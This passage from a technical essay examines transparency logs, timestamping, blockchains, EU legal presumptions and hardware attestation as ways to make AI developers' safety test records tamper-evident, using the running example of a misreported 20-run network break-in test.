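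Kuan's difficulty in finding a witness for his agent logs is partly out of date, because volunteers now run witnesses that any log can ask to use. Valsorda got his log onto a handful of them by submitting three lines to a public list. The supply is still thin. Transparency.dev counted 15 dedicated devices, called ArmoredWitnesses, in the hands of custodians around the world, but acknowledged that TrustFabric's reputation alone stood behind all of them. TrustFabric's newer witnesses include a staging service, and Transparency.dev describes the production version as still in preparation. The Swiss network operator IPng is in a similar position, with testing and staging witnesses running and a production one under construction, according to IPng's *Certificate Transparency*. An AI regulator that wanted 7 independent witnesses with guaranteed service would probably have to recruit some of them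 itself, perhaps from universities, audit firms and other countries' regulators. (Publishing log heads on a blockchain is an alternative that doesn't require a list of named witnesses.)

With a witnessed log, the regulator can rule out later changes and conflicting versions without trusting the keeper or the developer. It must still trust that fewer than 2*k* − *n* witnesses are dishonest, that whoever supplied the list of witnesses gave it the right public keys, and that its own software works. The keeper can still refuse records or stop answering requests, and the log head doesn't show whether the model really succeeded only twice.

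### SCITT: a standard for filing signed statements

The tree leaves practical questions open, such as who may file a record and what the filer gets back. In June 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force published a general answer as RFC 9943, in which Birkholz and colleagues describe an architecture called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust). They wrote it with software suppliers in mind, but the log doesn't have to interpret the statements filed in it, and their examples include security test results and release approvals.

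To file the 20-run record, the developer puts it in an envelope that names the issuer and the subject, here the model version, and signs it. If the record is too large or too sensitive to send, the envelope can contain its hash instead. The developer sends this signed statement to a transparency service, the standard's term for the record-keeper. The service checks the signature, applies its registration policy, adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt, which is an inclusion proof signed by the service. Anyone with the statement and the receipt can check both without contacting the service. The developer can file the same statement with several services and attach all the receipts.

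The registration policy sets the conditions for filing. It can accept anything from an authenticated sender, but the service must log the policy itself, apply the latest logged version, and keep enough information for an auditor to repeat every check. A policy can also depend on what is already in the log, so a service for AI safety records could refuse any test result whose test plan hasn't been logged. This would stop the developer from inventing its limit of 2 successes after filing the result. The developer could still run the test, look at the result, and then file the plan followed by the result. Birkholz and colleagues warn that entries may not be in the order in which issuers signed them.

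They are designed to let readers authenticate the issuer of each statement, audit the statement's history independently, and reach consistent answers. They are also designed to give issuers an efficient way to prove that a service logged their statements. The threat model allows for dishonest or compromised issuers and services, and the signatures are meant to provide evidence against whichever party cheated.

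The SCITT standard forbids a service to show different histories to different readers but doesn't prescribe how to prevent it. It suggests trusted hardware, consensus protocols or cryptographic evidence. Receipts must support inclusion proofs, but support for consistency proofs is optional. The regulator and the customer could therefore hold valid receipts from different trees, unless the service also has witnesses or something equivalent. A service that loses control of its signing key may also roll its log back to a point before the theft and continue from there. This is a sensible way to recover, but an honest developer who filed a record after that point would have to file it again, and a dishonest keeper could claim a theft to remove an awkward entry. Outside copies of the log would be the best defence against this.

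Birkholz and colleagues don't claim to stop dishonest issuers, and they admit that an issuer may register some statements and withhold others. They advise readers to reject any statement that lacks a receipt from a service they trust, which would stop the developer from giving the customer a private version of the record. This rule would not reveal a bad batch of runs that the developer never shows to anyone. The subject field lets readers collect every statement about one model, but the issuer chooses the subject's name. A developer could file two bad batches under the name of an internal prototype and the good one under the name of the released model.

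Corrections can mislead readers even when the developer is honest. If the developer files an amended result of 5 successes, the receipt for the original result of 2 remains valid, and a customer who receives only the old record and its receipt will see nothing wrong. Valsorda points out that an inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log, but not that it is the latest on its subject. To check that, a reader has to search the whole log. He and others are designing an index whose answers readers can verify, and he expects it to be ready for use before the end of 2026.

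### Sigstore and signed models

Sigstore, a free service for signing open-source software, deals with stolen and expired keys by using each key for only a few minutes. The signer logs in with an existing account, such as one from Google or GitHub. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate that links a new public key to that account and expires after ten minutes. The signer's software signs the release, records the signature and certificate in a public transparency log called Rekor, and discards the private key. Because the certificate expires so quickly, anyone who checks the signature later needs outside evidence of when it was made. Rekor used to supply the time itself, but version 2, released in 2025, leaves this to a separate timestamp authority.

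This arrangement works better for approvals than a company key on a server that forty employees can use. If the head of safety signs with her own account, the log records her address. Someone would have to take over her account to forge her approval, and the forgery would appear in the log under her name, where she could find it if she looked.

The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, has extended the technique to AI models with a library that reached version 1.0 in April 2025. A large model usually consists of many files, so the software hashes each one, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest, either through Sigstore or with the signer's own key. Someone who downloads the model can repeat the hashing and detect a changed, missing or added file.

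This kind of signature shows who published the files and that they arrived intact. For the 20-run record, its main use is to connect the test to the release. If the record includes the hash of the manifest, the regulator can compare that hash with the hash of the model that went on sale. But the developer wrote the hash into the record and may have run the test on other files. Most customers of the largest AI companies can't make the comparison because they use the model over the internet and never receive its files.

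### What happened to the logs of website certificates

Certificate Transparency has run on the public internet since 2013, which makes it the best evidence of how such logs behave over time. A browser accepts certificates from dozens of authorities, and any of them can issue one for any website. In 2011 hackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates. Google engineers responded by designing public logs where website owners could look up the certificates issued for their sites.

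Browsers gave the authorities a reason to take part. Chrome has required logging for all new certificates since 2018, and Firefox on desktop computers has since 2025. To save time, a log may return a signed promise to add the certificate within a fixed delay, commonly 24 hours, and browsers accept the promise. Laurie and colleagues calculate that a wrongly issued certificate could be in use for up to twice that delay before anyone could find it in the log. Newer logs of other kinds avoid this delay by having the reader's software check an inclusion proof instead.

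The logs soon exposed one of the largest authorities. In September 2015 Google searched a public log and found a certificate for google.com that it had never requested, issued by a subsidiary of Symantec. Symantec investigated and reported 23 improper test certificates. Google found more after searching the logs for a few minutes. Symantec looked again and found another 164, as well as 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. Google then required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 2016, and in 2018 Chrome stopped trusting Symantec's old certificates altogether. The case is strong evidence for the value of public logs, since Symantec's first count missed more than 2,600 certificates and outsiders could show that it was incomplete.

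The logs have also broken by accident. In 2021 a single bit flipped in a stored hash in DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log, probably because of a hardware fault. The log's software built the wrong value into the tree and signed the resulting head, so anyone who recomputed the tree from the certificates got a different head. DigiCert couldn't repair the damage because a corrected tree would have contradicted a head it had already signed, as a fraudulent keeper's tree would, so the log had to stop accepting certificates.

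More recent failures have been similar. A software bug put incorrect data into two entries of a log run by IPng, which retired the log on 8 September 2025, about two weeks after launching it. In *Static CT Logs*, a March 2026 post on a public forum, Vasily (2026) asked for usable logs that ran on something other than the two most common programs, and mentioned that a published list seemed to show all of Cloudflare's new logs as rejected. Luke Valenta replied that the logs had had intermittent outages, still unexplained, and that the Chrome team had rejected them for the time being to avoid a flood of alerts.

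Websites mostly kept working through these failures because browsers require each certificate to be in at least two logs. Safety records would need the same precaution. A developer with receipts from two independently run logs could still prove what it had filed if one failed, and wouldn't have to persuade a court that a broken tree was an accident.

### Twelve certificates that nobody noticed

An instructive failure occurred even though the logs worked perfectly. Cloudflare runs a service at the internet address 1.1.1.1 that millions of devices use to look up websites. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), the Croatian authority Fina CA issued twelve certificates for that address without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Anyone who had one of these certificates and its private key, and who could intercept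 users' traffic, could have impersonated the service to some users. Fina said it had entered the wrong address while testing its systems. Cloudflare found no evidence of an attack but couldn't verify Fina's assurance that the private keys had never left its control.

Fina had put the certificates in public logs, where anyone could find them. The first was valid from 18 February 2024, but the first public report in Cloudflare's timeline is a Hacker News post of 1 September 2025, more than eighteen months later. Fina revoked five of the twelve within about half an hour of issuing them, apparently because its staff had noticed the mistakes. Others stayed valid for weeks, including one that began in May 2025 and lasted more than 100 days. Cloudflare's staff then misjudged two direct reports, on 2 and 3 September, before a message on a public mailing list got their attention later on the 3rd.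 Fina had revoked all twelve by the following morning.

Cloudflare was as well equipped to notice as anyone, because it operates logs itself and runs a service that alerts customers to new certificates for their sites. It blames three failures of its own. The alert system didn't cover certificates for numerical addresses such as 1.1.1.1. The company's own domains generated more alerts than staff could review, and it hadn't built adequate filters. Because there were so many alerts, it also hadn't switched them on for all of its domains.

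The discovery also took some luck. Most programs that use 1.1.1.1 don't require certificates to be logged, so Fina could have skipped the logs, and Cloudflare says the discovery depended on Fina having used them. Once people looked, the case against Fina was easy to make. A public mailing-list post, *Incident Report*, listed certificates by serial number and compared them with the industry's rules and Fina's own published policy, both of which they appeared to break.

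### Who would read a log of AI safety records?

Valsorda writes that transparency logs are "useless without monitoring", and compares unmonitored logs to backups that nobody restores. Website owners are the natural monitors for Certificate Transparency. They have a strong interest in certificates for their own names and know which ones they ordered, so they can tell something is wrong as soon as they see one they didn't request. Cloudflare had both the interest and the knowledge, but still missed twelve certificates.

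For the 20-run record, hardly anyone outside the developer is in that position. The regulator may have a duty to read the log, but it doesn't know how many batches of runs there were. Customers know even less, and many would lack the expertise to judge a break-in test. Rival developers have the expertise and a motive to find fault, so they could be useful readers, although their complaints would need checking. All of them could find contradictions between entries, a test plan with no result after several months, or a released model whose hash appears in no test record. Software could do much of this searching if the log's designers put enough information in each entry, but that conflicts with the developer's wish to keep its test results confidential.

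The closest equivalents to the website owner are the people present at the tests, namely the developer's engineers and any outside assessor. They know what the model did in each run and would recognise a missing or altered result. An assessor could check the entry the next day and report it if it showed 2 successes instead of 5. An engineer could do the same, but would be accusing her own employer, so a log of safety records probably needs a protected way for staff to report problems. Someone would also have to be responsible for acting on the reports, since Cloudflare received two correct ones and set both aside.

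## Timestamps and blockchains

The regulator also needs to know whether staff tested the model before or after its release. Witnesses usually date their signatures, but a reader has to trust the witnesses' clocks, and many records never enter a witnessed log. A timestamp addresses this by proving that data existed no later than a given time.

A timestamp doesn't prove when someone made the data. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, point out that any amount of time can pass between writing a document and stamping it, so a timestamp is evidence only that nobody back-dated the document. A developer could run a test in March and stamp the record in June. A timestamp also doesn't show whether a conflicting version of the record exists.

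### A signed time

A timestamping authority is a company or public body that signs hashes together with the time. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), known as RFC 3161, sets out the standard procedure. The developer's software hashes the 20-run record and sends the hash to the authority. The authority adds the time, a serial number and a reference to the policy it follows, signs all of this and returns it as a token. The regulator can check the token with the authority's public key.

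The authority never sees the record. Adams and colleagues forbid it to name the requester in the token or to examine the hash, except to check its length. So a token shows, for example, that a hash existed at 14:00 on Tuesday, but not who submitted it.

For this reason the developer should sign the record first and then get a token for the signature. The token also gives readers the outside evidence of time they need if the key is stolen. The regulator checks that the developer's certificate was valid, and not yet revoked, at the time in the token. However, the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd notes in *OpenTimestamps announcement* that a thief could issue a back-dated revocation to disown earlier signatures. A developer who regrets a record could do the same, so revocations need timestamps too.

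A token can include the accuracy of its time. If two tokens are each accurate to one second, we can tell which came first only if their times differ by more than two seconds or the authority guarantees the order of its tokens. This is precise enough to show that the developer stamped its test plan before its result.

The regulator has to trust the authority, which could sign a false time. Theft of the authority's key would be worse. Adams and colleagues say that nobody could then trust any token signed with it, including the genuine ones. They suggest that the authority keep a record of every token it issues, or that users get tokens from two authorities.

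### Linked timestamps and newspapers

Haber and Stornetta wanted a service that couldn't issue a false time even if it tried. They started from the laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to slip in an entry later. Their service numbers its certificates and includes data from each one in the next. If the 20-run record is request number 500, the developer receives a signed copy of

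*C*₅₀₀ = (500, *t*₅₀₀, *id*₅₀₀, *y*₅₀₀, *L*₅₀₀)

*L*₅₀₀ = (*t*₄₉₉, *id*₄₉₉, *y*₄₉₉, H(*L*₄₉₉))

Here *t* is the time, *id* identifies the customer, *y* is the hash of the customer's record, and *L* is the link to the previous request. When request 501 arrives, the service tells the developer which customer made it. A sceptical regulator can ask that customer for certificate 501, which contains *y*₅₀₀, and then go on to certificates 502 and 503.

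Suppose the developer bribes the service to backdate the record by a week, placing it between requests 310 and 311. Customer 311 already has a certificate that contains *y*₃₁₀, so the false record can't be inserted between them. The service can't post-date a record either, because it would need hashes from requests that nobody has made yet. The only fraud left is to invent a chain of customers longer than the regulator is willing to check.

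Haber and Stornetta also proposed a scheme without a central service, which uses the record's hash to choose *k* users at random to sign the time. If a fraction ε of users are dishonest, a cheat has to try about ε⁻ᵏ hashes to find one that yields only dishonest signers. If half the users are dishonest and *k* is 80, that is about 10²⁴ attempts. But few organisations could count on 80 strangers to answer at once, and it was the linked version that became a business.

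Publishing the hashes makes it much harder to invent a chain of customers. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) proposes combining many customers' hashes in a tree and printing the top hash in a newspaper every day. Libraries in many places keep newspapers on microfilm, and a forger would have to alter every copy. Each customer stores its own record and the few hashes on the path to the top, and no longer needs the service or the other customers to prove the record's date. The company Surety has run such a chain since 1995. Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) includes 2018 photographs of Haber with that day's New York Times and the hash circled in red.

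If someone finds a way to produce two documents with the same hash, every timestamp that relied on that hash function comes into doubt, whereas a payment that went through before the discovery stays valid. The owner can renew a timestamp by stamping it again with a newer method before the old one fails. In 1991 Haber and Stornetta wrote that it was enough to stamp the old certificate. A year later they and Bayer corrected this, writing that the owner has to stamp the record and its certificate together because otherwise a forger could later swap in another record with the same old hash.

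Haber and Stornetta's most useful advice for safety records may be to timestamp everything. They describe a company that adds the hash of every document to a daily log and timestamps the log each evening. By the time anyone learns which documents are incriminating, it is too late to alter them without detection. A developer that did this with all its test records would have much stronger evidence than one that timestamped only the records it expected to need.

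### A hash in the Bitcoin blockchain

A blockchain is a log that no single party keeps. Thousands of computers hold copies of Bitcoin's blockchain, and new entries are added in batches called blocks, about one every ten minutes. Each block contains the hash of the previous one. To add a block, computers called miners compete to solve a puzzle that takes an enormous amount of computation, and readers accept the chain that represents the most work. Anyone who wanted to change an old block would have to redo its puzzle and those of all later blocks, and overtake the chain that the rest of the network is still extending.

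OpenTimestamps, a free service that Todd launched in 2016, uses this log to date files. It works as follows.

1. The developer's software hashes the record, joins a random number to the hash and hashes the result, so that outsiders can't guess the record.
2. It sends this value to two servers. Each server combines all the values that it received within one second into a hash tree, adds the top hash to a public list called a calendar, and replies with the developer's path through the tree.
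3. The server later combines the hashes on its calendar into a larger tree and puts the top hash in a Bitcoin transaction. This step usually takes a few hours.
4. A miner includes the transaction in a block. Bitcoin arranges the transactions in each block as a hash tree too, and the top hash goes into the block's 80-byte header, next to the time.
5. The developer's software fetches the rest of the path and stores it with the record.

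The regulator starts from the record, repeats each hash on the path, and compares the last value with the block header in its own copy of the blockchain. It doesn't need the servers for this check. The servers can lose a timestamp or refuse to make one, but they can't forge one. Until step 5, the proof depends on a server continuing to run, so the software uses two by default.

One transaction can cover any number of records. Todd stamped 750,000,000 files from the Internet Archive, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive*, and he used one Bitcoin transaction, according to the title of his own post. In a single balanced tree of that size, each file's path to the top takes at most 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

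The date is less exact than one from a timestamping authority. Miners write the time in the block header themselves, and Todd expects it to be right to within two or three hours, and almost certainly within a day. Todd (2016), in *Interpreting nTime for the purpose of Bitcoin-attested timestamps*, worked out a cautious way to read it. The reader takes the latest time found in the record's block and the *N* − 1 blocks after it, then adds two hours for honest errors. The result is too early only if dishonest miners made all *N* blocks. If they have a share *q* of the computing power, the probability of that is

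*q*ᴺ

If dishonest miners hold half the mining power and *N* = 7, the chance that they find all seven blocks in a row is below 1%. A record whose block appeared at noon would get a time of about 3 p.m. Tom Harding replied that the formula covers only miners who happen to find *N* blocks in a row, and ignores those who build a rival chain. Todd agreed that he had assumed dishonest miners would not give up income by mining blocks that the network rejects. A regulator whose software follows the main chain would also reject those blocks, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

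An error of a few hours doesn't matter when the question is whether the test took place a week before release or a week after, but it can obscure whether a plan came before a result from the same afternoon. Todd warns that an earlier timestamp can end up in a later block, so the developer shouldn't rely on the blocks to show the order.

### Adding an earliest date

A record can also show that it was made after a certain time. According to Bayer and colleagues, its author has to report an event that nobody could have predicted before then. They write that to prove a document was made before a certain time, the author has to cause an event that depends on the document and that others can observe.

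The hash of the newest Bitcoin block is a convenient unpredictable value. If the 20-run record includes a block hash from 9 a.m. on Tuesday, and an authority timestamps the record at 6 p.m. that day, then somebody finished the file between those times. But staff could have copied a month-old result into a new file and added the block hash at the top.

The block hash can date the test itself only if it affects what happens in the test. The developer could use it to generate the passwords and network addresses in the practice network. A transcript in which the model finds one of those passwords can't be older than the block, unless someone edited an old transcript to match. If the developer also stamped its test plan on Monday, the regulator can tell that the plan, with its limit of 2 successes, came before these 20 runs. The regulator still can't tell whether staff had already tried the same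 test with other passwords.

A regulator could send the developer a random number of its own instead. This gives the regulator stronger assurance, since it knows nobody else had the number, but a later reader would have to trust the regulator's account of when it sent the number.

### Two contradictory reports

Todd illustrates the main gap in all these methods with a colleague who wrote one thing in a chat last year and now claims to have written another. A timestamped copy of the chat may not settle the dispute, because anyone who expected it could have timestamped two conflicting copies.

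The developer can do the same with its safety test. The day before release, it writes report A, with 2 successes, and report B, with 5 successes and a stern warning. It timestamps both and publishes neither. If a regulator later asks whether the model passed, the developer produces A. If outside researchers show that the model breaks into networks easily and question the developer's tests, it produces B.

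The mathematics gives no hint of the trick. Say that the developer salts and hashes the two reports to get *a* and *b*, and puts

*p* = H(*a* ‖ *b*)

in a blockchain. To prove the date of A, it reveals A, the salt and *b*. The regulator computes *a*, joins *b* to it, gets *p*, and finds *p* in a block from the right day. It has the hash of the other report in front of it, but can't tell whether *b* stands for a report, a photograph or some other customer's invoice. The proof for B works equally well. Tokens from an authority or hashes in a newspaper would have the same weakness.

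A single numbered log would expose it. Suppose the regulator accepts safety records only from one log, which the developer named in advance. The log has 60 entries, with report A as entry 57 and report B as entry 58. When the developer produces A, the regulator can ask for all 60. The developer must either open entry 58 or refuse to. It can't pass off something harmless as entry 58, because the hash wouldn't match.

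The single log matters because a developer with two could put A in one and B in the other, then timestamp the heads of both. The regulator therefore has to know beforehand which log counts, and someone has to check that that log has only one version.

### Public and permissioned blockchains

Wüst and Gervais, in *Do you need a Blockchain?* (2017), distinguish blockchains by who may extend them. Anyone can help extend a permissionless blockchain, such as Bitcoin or Ethereum, while a central body decides who can help extend a permissioned one. The members of a permissioned blockchain might be banks or, for safety records, AI companies, regulators and universities. They vote on each new batch of entries, and the usual protocols work as long as fewer than a third of the members are dishonest, which is similar to the signature requirement for witnesses.

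Ethereum replaced mining with deposits in 2022. Validators lock up currency, vote on new blocks, and lose part of their deposit if others prove that they voted for two conflicting versions. Because space on Ethereum is expensive, many users turn to layer-2 networks, which process transactions separately and settle them on Ethereum in batches. A single operator usually decides the order of transactions on a layer-2 network. If the operator refuses a transaction, users can typically submit it through Ethereum.

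The fees in the table come from *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), which measured the computation needed to store one hash on a test network and projected the cost from assumed prices.

| System | Who orders the entries | What it takes to rewrite them | Fee per hash | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin, through OpenTimestamps | Miners | More computing power than the honest miners have | None for the user | A few hours |
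| Ethereum | Validators | Control of a large share of the deposits, and the loss of many of them | $6.89 | About 15 minutes |
| Layer-2 network | Usually one operator | The operator's help before settlement, an attack on Ethereum afterwards | $0.002 | Seconds, but longer for settlement |
| Permissioned ledger | Named organisations | Agreement among enough members | Usually none, but members pay the running costs | Seconds |

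All four depend on somebody keeping copies. The Bitcoin headers needed to check a timestamp grow by only about 4 megabytes a year, so copies would probably still exist if people stopped using the currency, though without active miners a reader would have to judge which copy was genuine. Layer-2 networks are more fragile because they commonly post their data to Ethereum in a form that its computers delete after about 18 days, so later readers depend on archives. A permissioned ledger lasts as long as its members keep paying for it.

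The Ethereum Attestation Service is a free set of programs that runs on these networks and gives signed statements a common format. An assessor could pick or create a template with fields for the model version, the number of runs and the number of successes, fill it in, and sign it with the key to its Ethereum account. The assessor can store the statement on the blockchain, where anyone can read it, or keep it private and store only its hash. The assessor can also revoke the statement later, and readers can see that it was revoked.

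These are statements by people or companies, not hardware attestations. The service adds a format but no protection, so the order of records, the fees and whether the records survive all depend on the underlying blockchain. Nobody checks who opens an account, so a reader needs another source to learn which account belongs to the assessor, and a developer can publish its second report from a different account.

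### Agent Flight Recorder

A September 2026 prototype by Bindschaedler and colleagues keeps a blockchain-anchored log for AI agents. It records each action in eight fields: the action the model proposed, the verdicts of any automatic safety rules, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the sources the agent had read, the software versions, and any agent that delegated the task. It leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because its format varies from model to model and because providers may forbid storing it.

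The software links the events in a chain and combines every 100 of them in a hash tree. If *M*ₜ is the top of the newest tree, it computes

*R*ₜ = H(*M*ₜ ‖ *R*ₜ₋₁)

and sends *R*ₜ to a small program on a blockchain, which stores it with a batch number, the sender's account and the time. The records stay with the operator. Each *R* depends on the one before, so a missing batch leaves a visible gap.

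Recording an event takes little time or storage. Plain logging took a median of 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes per event, and the full system took 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes. (The abstract gives 48 microseconds as the added delay, but that is roughly the total. The increase is about 27.) Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on Ethereum or $2.30 on a layer-2 network. If each of the 20 runs took 500 actions, the developer would pay $689 on Ethereum or 23 cents on the layer-2 network to anchor the whole test in batches of the same size, or $6.89 to anchor it on Ethereum once at the end.

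Frequent anchoring shortens the period in which an intruder can rewrite events unnoticed. At one event per second, anchoring in batches of 100 makes that period 100 seconds. The developer could afford batches of 10 on a layer-2 network, which would cost $22.95 per 100,000 events.

To test detection, Bindschaedler and colleagues edited, deleted and reordered events at ten positions in a log of 10,000. On its own, the chain missed edits and deletions of the last event, but the trees caught those too. They also created a second version of the log that branched off from the first. Only the anchored system detected it, and it did so in all ten cases. The set-up almost guaranteed that result, because the checker compared the second version with hashes already identified as coming from the first. A reader who doesn't know which account and program are authoritative could accept the wrong version.

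The experiments used mostly simulated agents and didn't include a timestamping authority or a transparency log, so the comparison with those is based on reasoning rather than experiment. The prototype can't detect an action that never reached the recorder, and Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude completeness from its goals. An operator can also delay anchoring records until it is satisfied with them, unless an outsider watches for late hashes.

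### When the parties need a blockchain

Wüst and Gervais argue that a blockchain makes sense only when several parties who distrust one another want to change a shared record and won't accept a common third party that is always online. They turn this into a series of questions, and recommend an ordinary database if only one party writes to the record, if the parties accept such a trusted third party, or if all the writers trust one another. They recommend a permissioned blockchain if the writers are known but distrust one another, and a permissionless one only if the writers aren't known in advance.

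A database seems inadequate for the 20-run record, although Wüst and Gervais's questions would lead to one because the record has a single writer. The regulator suspects that writer, and Wüst and Gervais themselves note that a central keeper can give different readers entirely different views. Still, the remedy could be a witnessed log rather than a blockchain. Under the same questions, rival states that want a shared log of AI tests would need a permissioned ledger rather than a public chain with a currency attached, because they would be known writers who distrust one another.

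In his reply *Do you need a Blockchain?*, Gerard (2018) goes further. He thinks that append-only logs with cryptographic protection deserve wider use, but that distributing them is mostly superfluous and that practically nobody needs a permissioned blockchain. In his view, real cases almost always have some trusted party or central administrator.

The best argument for public blockchains is that they can help in disputes nobody foresaw. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that with a timestamping authority or a transparency log, the parties must have agreed in advance whom to trust. A developer that anchors its log in 2026 doesn't know who will challenge it in 2027. The challenger could be a foreign court, an insurer, or a company whose network the model broke into, none of which had a say in choosing the witnesses. Any of them can read a public blockchain, but they still have to learn which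 account belonged to the developer and get the records themselves, which the developer may have lost or may refuse to hand over. Bindschaedler and colleagues concede that an authority or a log may be cheaper and simpler for two parties with an agreed auditor.

For a log that already has witnesses, a blockchain adds a date that doesn't depend on their clocks and a copy of the log head that survives if the log closes. It can also limit the damage if too many witnesses are dishonest, but only if the keeper must publish its heads in one fixed place. With OpenTimestamps alone, a keeper who maintains two versions of a log could stamp the head of each, just as the developer stamped two reports. Agent Flight Recorder treats the first hash filed under a given batch number and account as valid, and a second as evidence of cheating. A keeper could collect witness signatures for every new head within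 seconds and anchor one head a day this way, for less than a dollar a year at the projected layer-2 fee.

None of this makes the entries true, and since nobody can easily erase a public blockchain, only hashes should go there.

### Presumptions in EU law

Under Article 41 of the EU's eIDAS regulation, which covers electronic identification and trust services, courts presume that the date and time in a qualified electronic timestamp are accurate and that the stamped data are intact. This can spare a court from following a hash through 30 steps. The opposing side can still try to prove otherwise, but it bears the burden of proof. To issue qualified timestamps, a provider must obtain qualified status from a national supervisory body, use an accurate time source, and sign or seal each stamp or use an equivalent method.

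A 2024 amendment created a similar category for ledgers. Under Article 45k, records in a qualified electronic ledger are presumed to be intact and in a unique and accurate chronological order. Article 45l requires one or more qualified providers to create and manage the ledger, which must establish the origin of the records, keep them in a unique chronological sequence, and make any later change immediately detectable.

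Bitcoin and Ethereum can't meet these conditions as they stand, because no qualified provider manages them. A permissioned ledger or a log run by one company could, since the regulation doesn't require a blockchain. A court cannot reject an ordinary timestamp or ledger merely because it is electronic or lacks qualified status. A developer with an OpenTimestamps proof can therefore use it as evidence, but has to persuade the court that the method is reliable.

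Both sets of rules are in force in 2026, but the timestamp rules are much more established. Companies have been able to buy qualified timestamps since 2016. The ledger rules took effect only in May 2024, and the amendment gave the European Commission until May 2025 to list the technical standards, so courts have had little opportunity to apply these rules. For now, a European developer that wants a legal presumption for the date of its 20-run record would do best to buy a qualified timestamp. If it bought one for each of its two contradictory reports, a court would presume that both dates were correct, but not that either report was true.

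## Hardware attestation of how a record was produced

Hardware attestation ties a record to the program that produced it. Logs and timestamps protect a record only after someone has made it. If a developer timestamps two contradictory reports, the timestamps prove when each one existed but not which one came from the test. With hardware attestation, a chip signs a statement of which software the machine loaded into a protected environment, and that software signs the result it computed. If the software runs the break-in test and counts the successes itself, the developer's staff have no chance to record 2 successes instead of 5.

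### Measuring a program and signing its result

The protected environment, or trusted execution environment, is a part of a processor that isolates a program from the machine's owner. The chip encrypts the program's memory, so an administrator who controls the rest of the machine can't read it. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, two current versions for servers, can protect an entire virtual machine. As Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) explain in *Double Blind Evals*, the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key.

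Suppose the regulator wants the 20-run record made this way. It first sends the developer a nonce, a random number that nobody could have predicted. The machine then starts the protected environment, and each layer of software hashes the next before running it. In simplified form,

*m*₁ = H(firmware)

*m*₂ = H(*m*₁ ‖ operating system)

*m*₃ = H(*m*₂ ‖ test program)

*m*₄ = H(*m*₃ ‖ model)

The last value is the measurement. One changed character in the scoring script would change *m*₃ and therefore *m*₄. The test program creates a temporary key pair, and the chip signs the measurement, the nonce *n* and the temporary public key *pk* together:

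*A* = Sign(*m*₄ ‖ *n* ‖ *pk*)

The program runs the 20 attempts, counts the successes, and signs the transcripts and the total with the temporary private key, which never leaves the protected memory.

To check the record, the regulator follows the certificates from the chip's key up to the manufacturer, verifies the chip's signature on *A*, and confirms that *n* is the number it sent. It compares *m*₄ with a reference value, a published measurement of the software it expects. Then it uses *pk* to check the signature on the result.

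A measurement is a number that a regulator can interpret only if someone can link it to readable code. Trask and colleagues therefore build their software so that anyone who compiles the public source gets the same bits, and so the same measurement. One honest person can expose a substituted program by repeating the build and publishing the mismatch. The lowest layers, such as the chip's firmware, are closed source, so nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild them.

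*RFC 9334*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out the general architecture and the now-standard names for the roles. The attester is the machine that produces the evidence, here the developer's test server. A verifier appraises the evidence, and a relying party acts on the verdict. The verifier needs an endorser, usually the chip maker, to certify the chip and a reference value provider to publish the expected measurements. The regulator could verify the evidence itself or forward it to a specialist. A developer with thousands of customers could instead obtain one signed verdict and show it to all of them, as a traveller shows a passport. The customers would then have to trust the verifier but wouldn't need to understand the chip.

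Birkholz and colleagues also explain that the nonce shows only that the chip signed after the regulator chose the number. The program could have computed the signed values long before. The test program should therefore build the nonce into the practice network's passwords, as it could with a block hash, which means the regulator has to send the nonce before the first run. A timestamp is still useful for establishing the finishing time, because many protected environments have no trustworthy clock.

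The measurement also covers the software only as it was at launch. An intruder who later exploits a bug can change what the program does without changing *m*₄. MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*, a 2026 draft, aims to extend the checks to running software, an area it describes as "largely undefined" at present.

The break-in test also needs a network for the model to attack. If this practice network runs on ordinary machines outside the protected environment, the developer can make it harder to break into without changing the attestation. To prevent this, either the test program must simulate the whole network inside the environment, or every machine in the network needs its own attestation. RFC 9334 allows for the second option with a lead attester that gathers evidence from the others, as the main unit of a large router does for its slots.

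### Attestable Audits

Four computer scientists at Cambridge worked out a complete scheme of this kind in *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025). It is designed for cases where the developer won't give an auditor its model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and the auditor won't share its test questions because the developer could train the model on them. Both parties send encrypted files into an environment that neither can look inside.

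The first step, preparation, is optional and helps when the full model doesn't fit into protected memory. The environment quantises the model *M*, storing its weights at lower precision, and publishes an attestation that links the hash of *M* to the hash of the compressed model *M*_q.

In the audit step, a fresh environment creates a key and publishes an attestation that contains it. The developer and the auditor each check the attestation before encrypting their files to that key. The environment runs the audit code on the audit data against *M*_q, inside a sandbox that stops either party's code from interfering with the measurements. It then publishes a single combined result *R* in a transparency log, with an attestation that should bind *R* to the hashes of the model and the audit. (The pseudocode for this step passes only those two hashes to the chip. Anyone who builds the system would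 have to add *R*, since otherwise the developer could print a better score beside a valid signature.)

In the last step, inference, the service that customers use also runs in a protected environment. It downloads the earlier attestations and shuts down if the hash of the loaded model doesn't match. With every answer, the customer receives an attestation of the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and *R*. A customer who gets a dangerous answer from a model with a good score can take that attestation to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

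Schnabl and colleagues set six security goals for the design.

| Goal | How the design pursues it |
|---|---|
| **Model verifiability**: readers can tell which model the audit tested | The attestation includes hashes of the weights and code |
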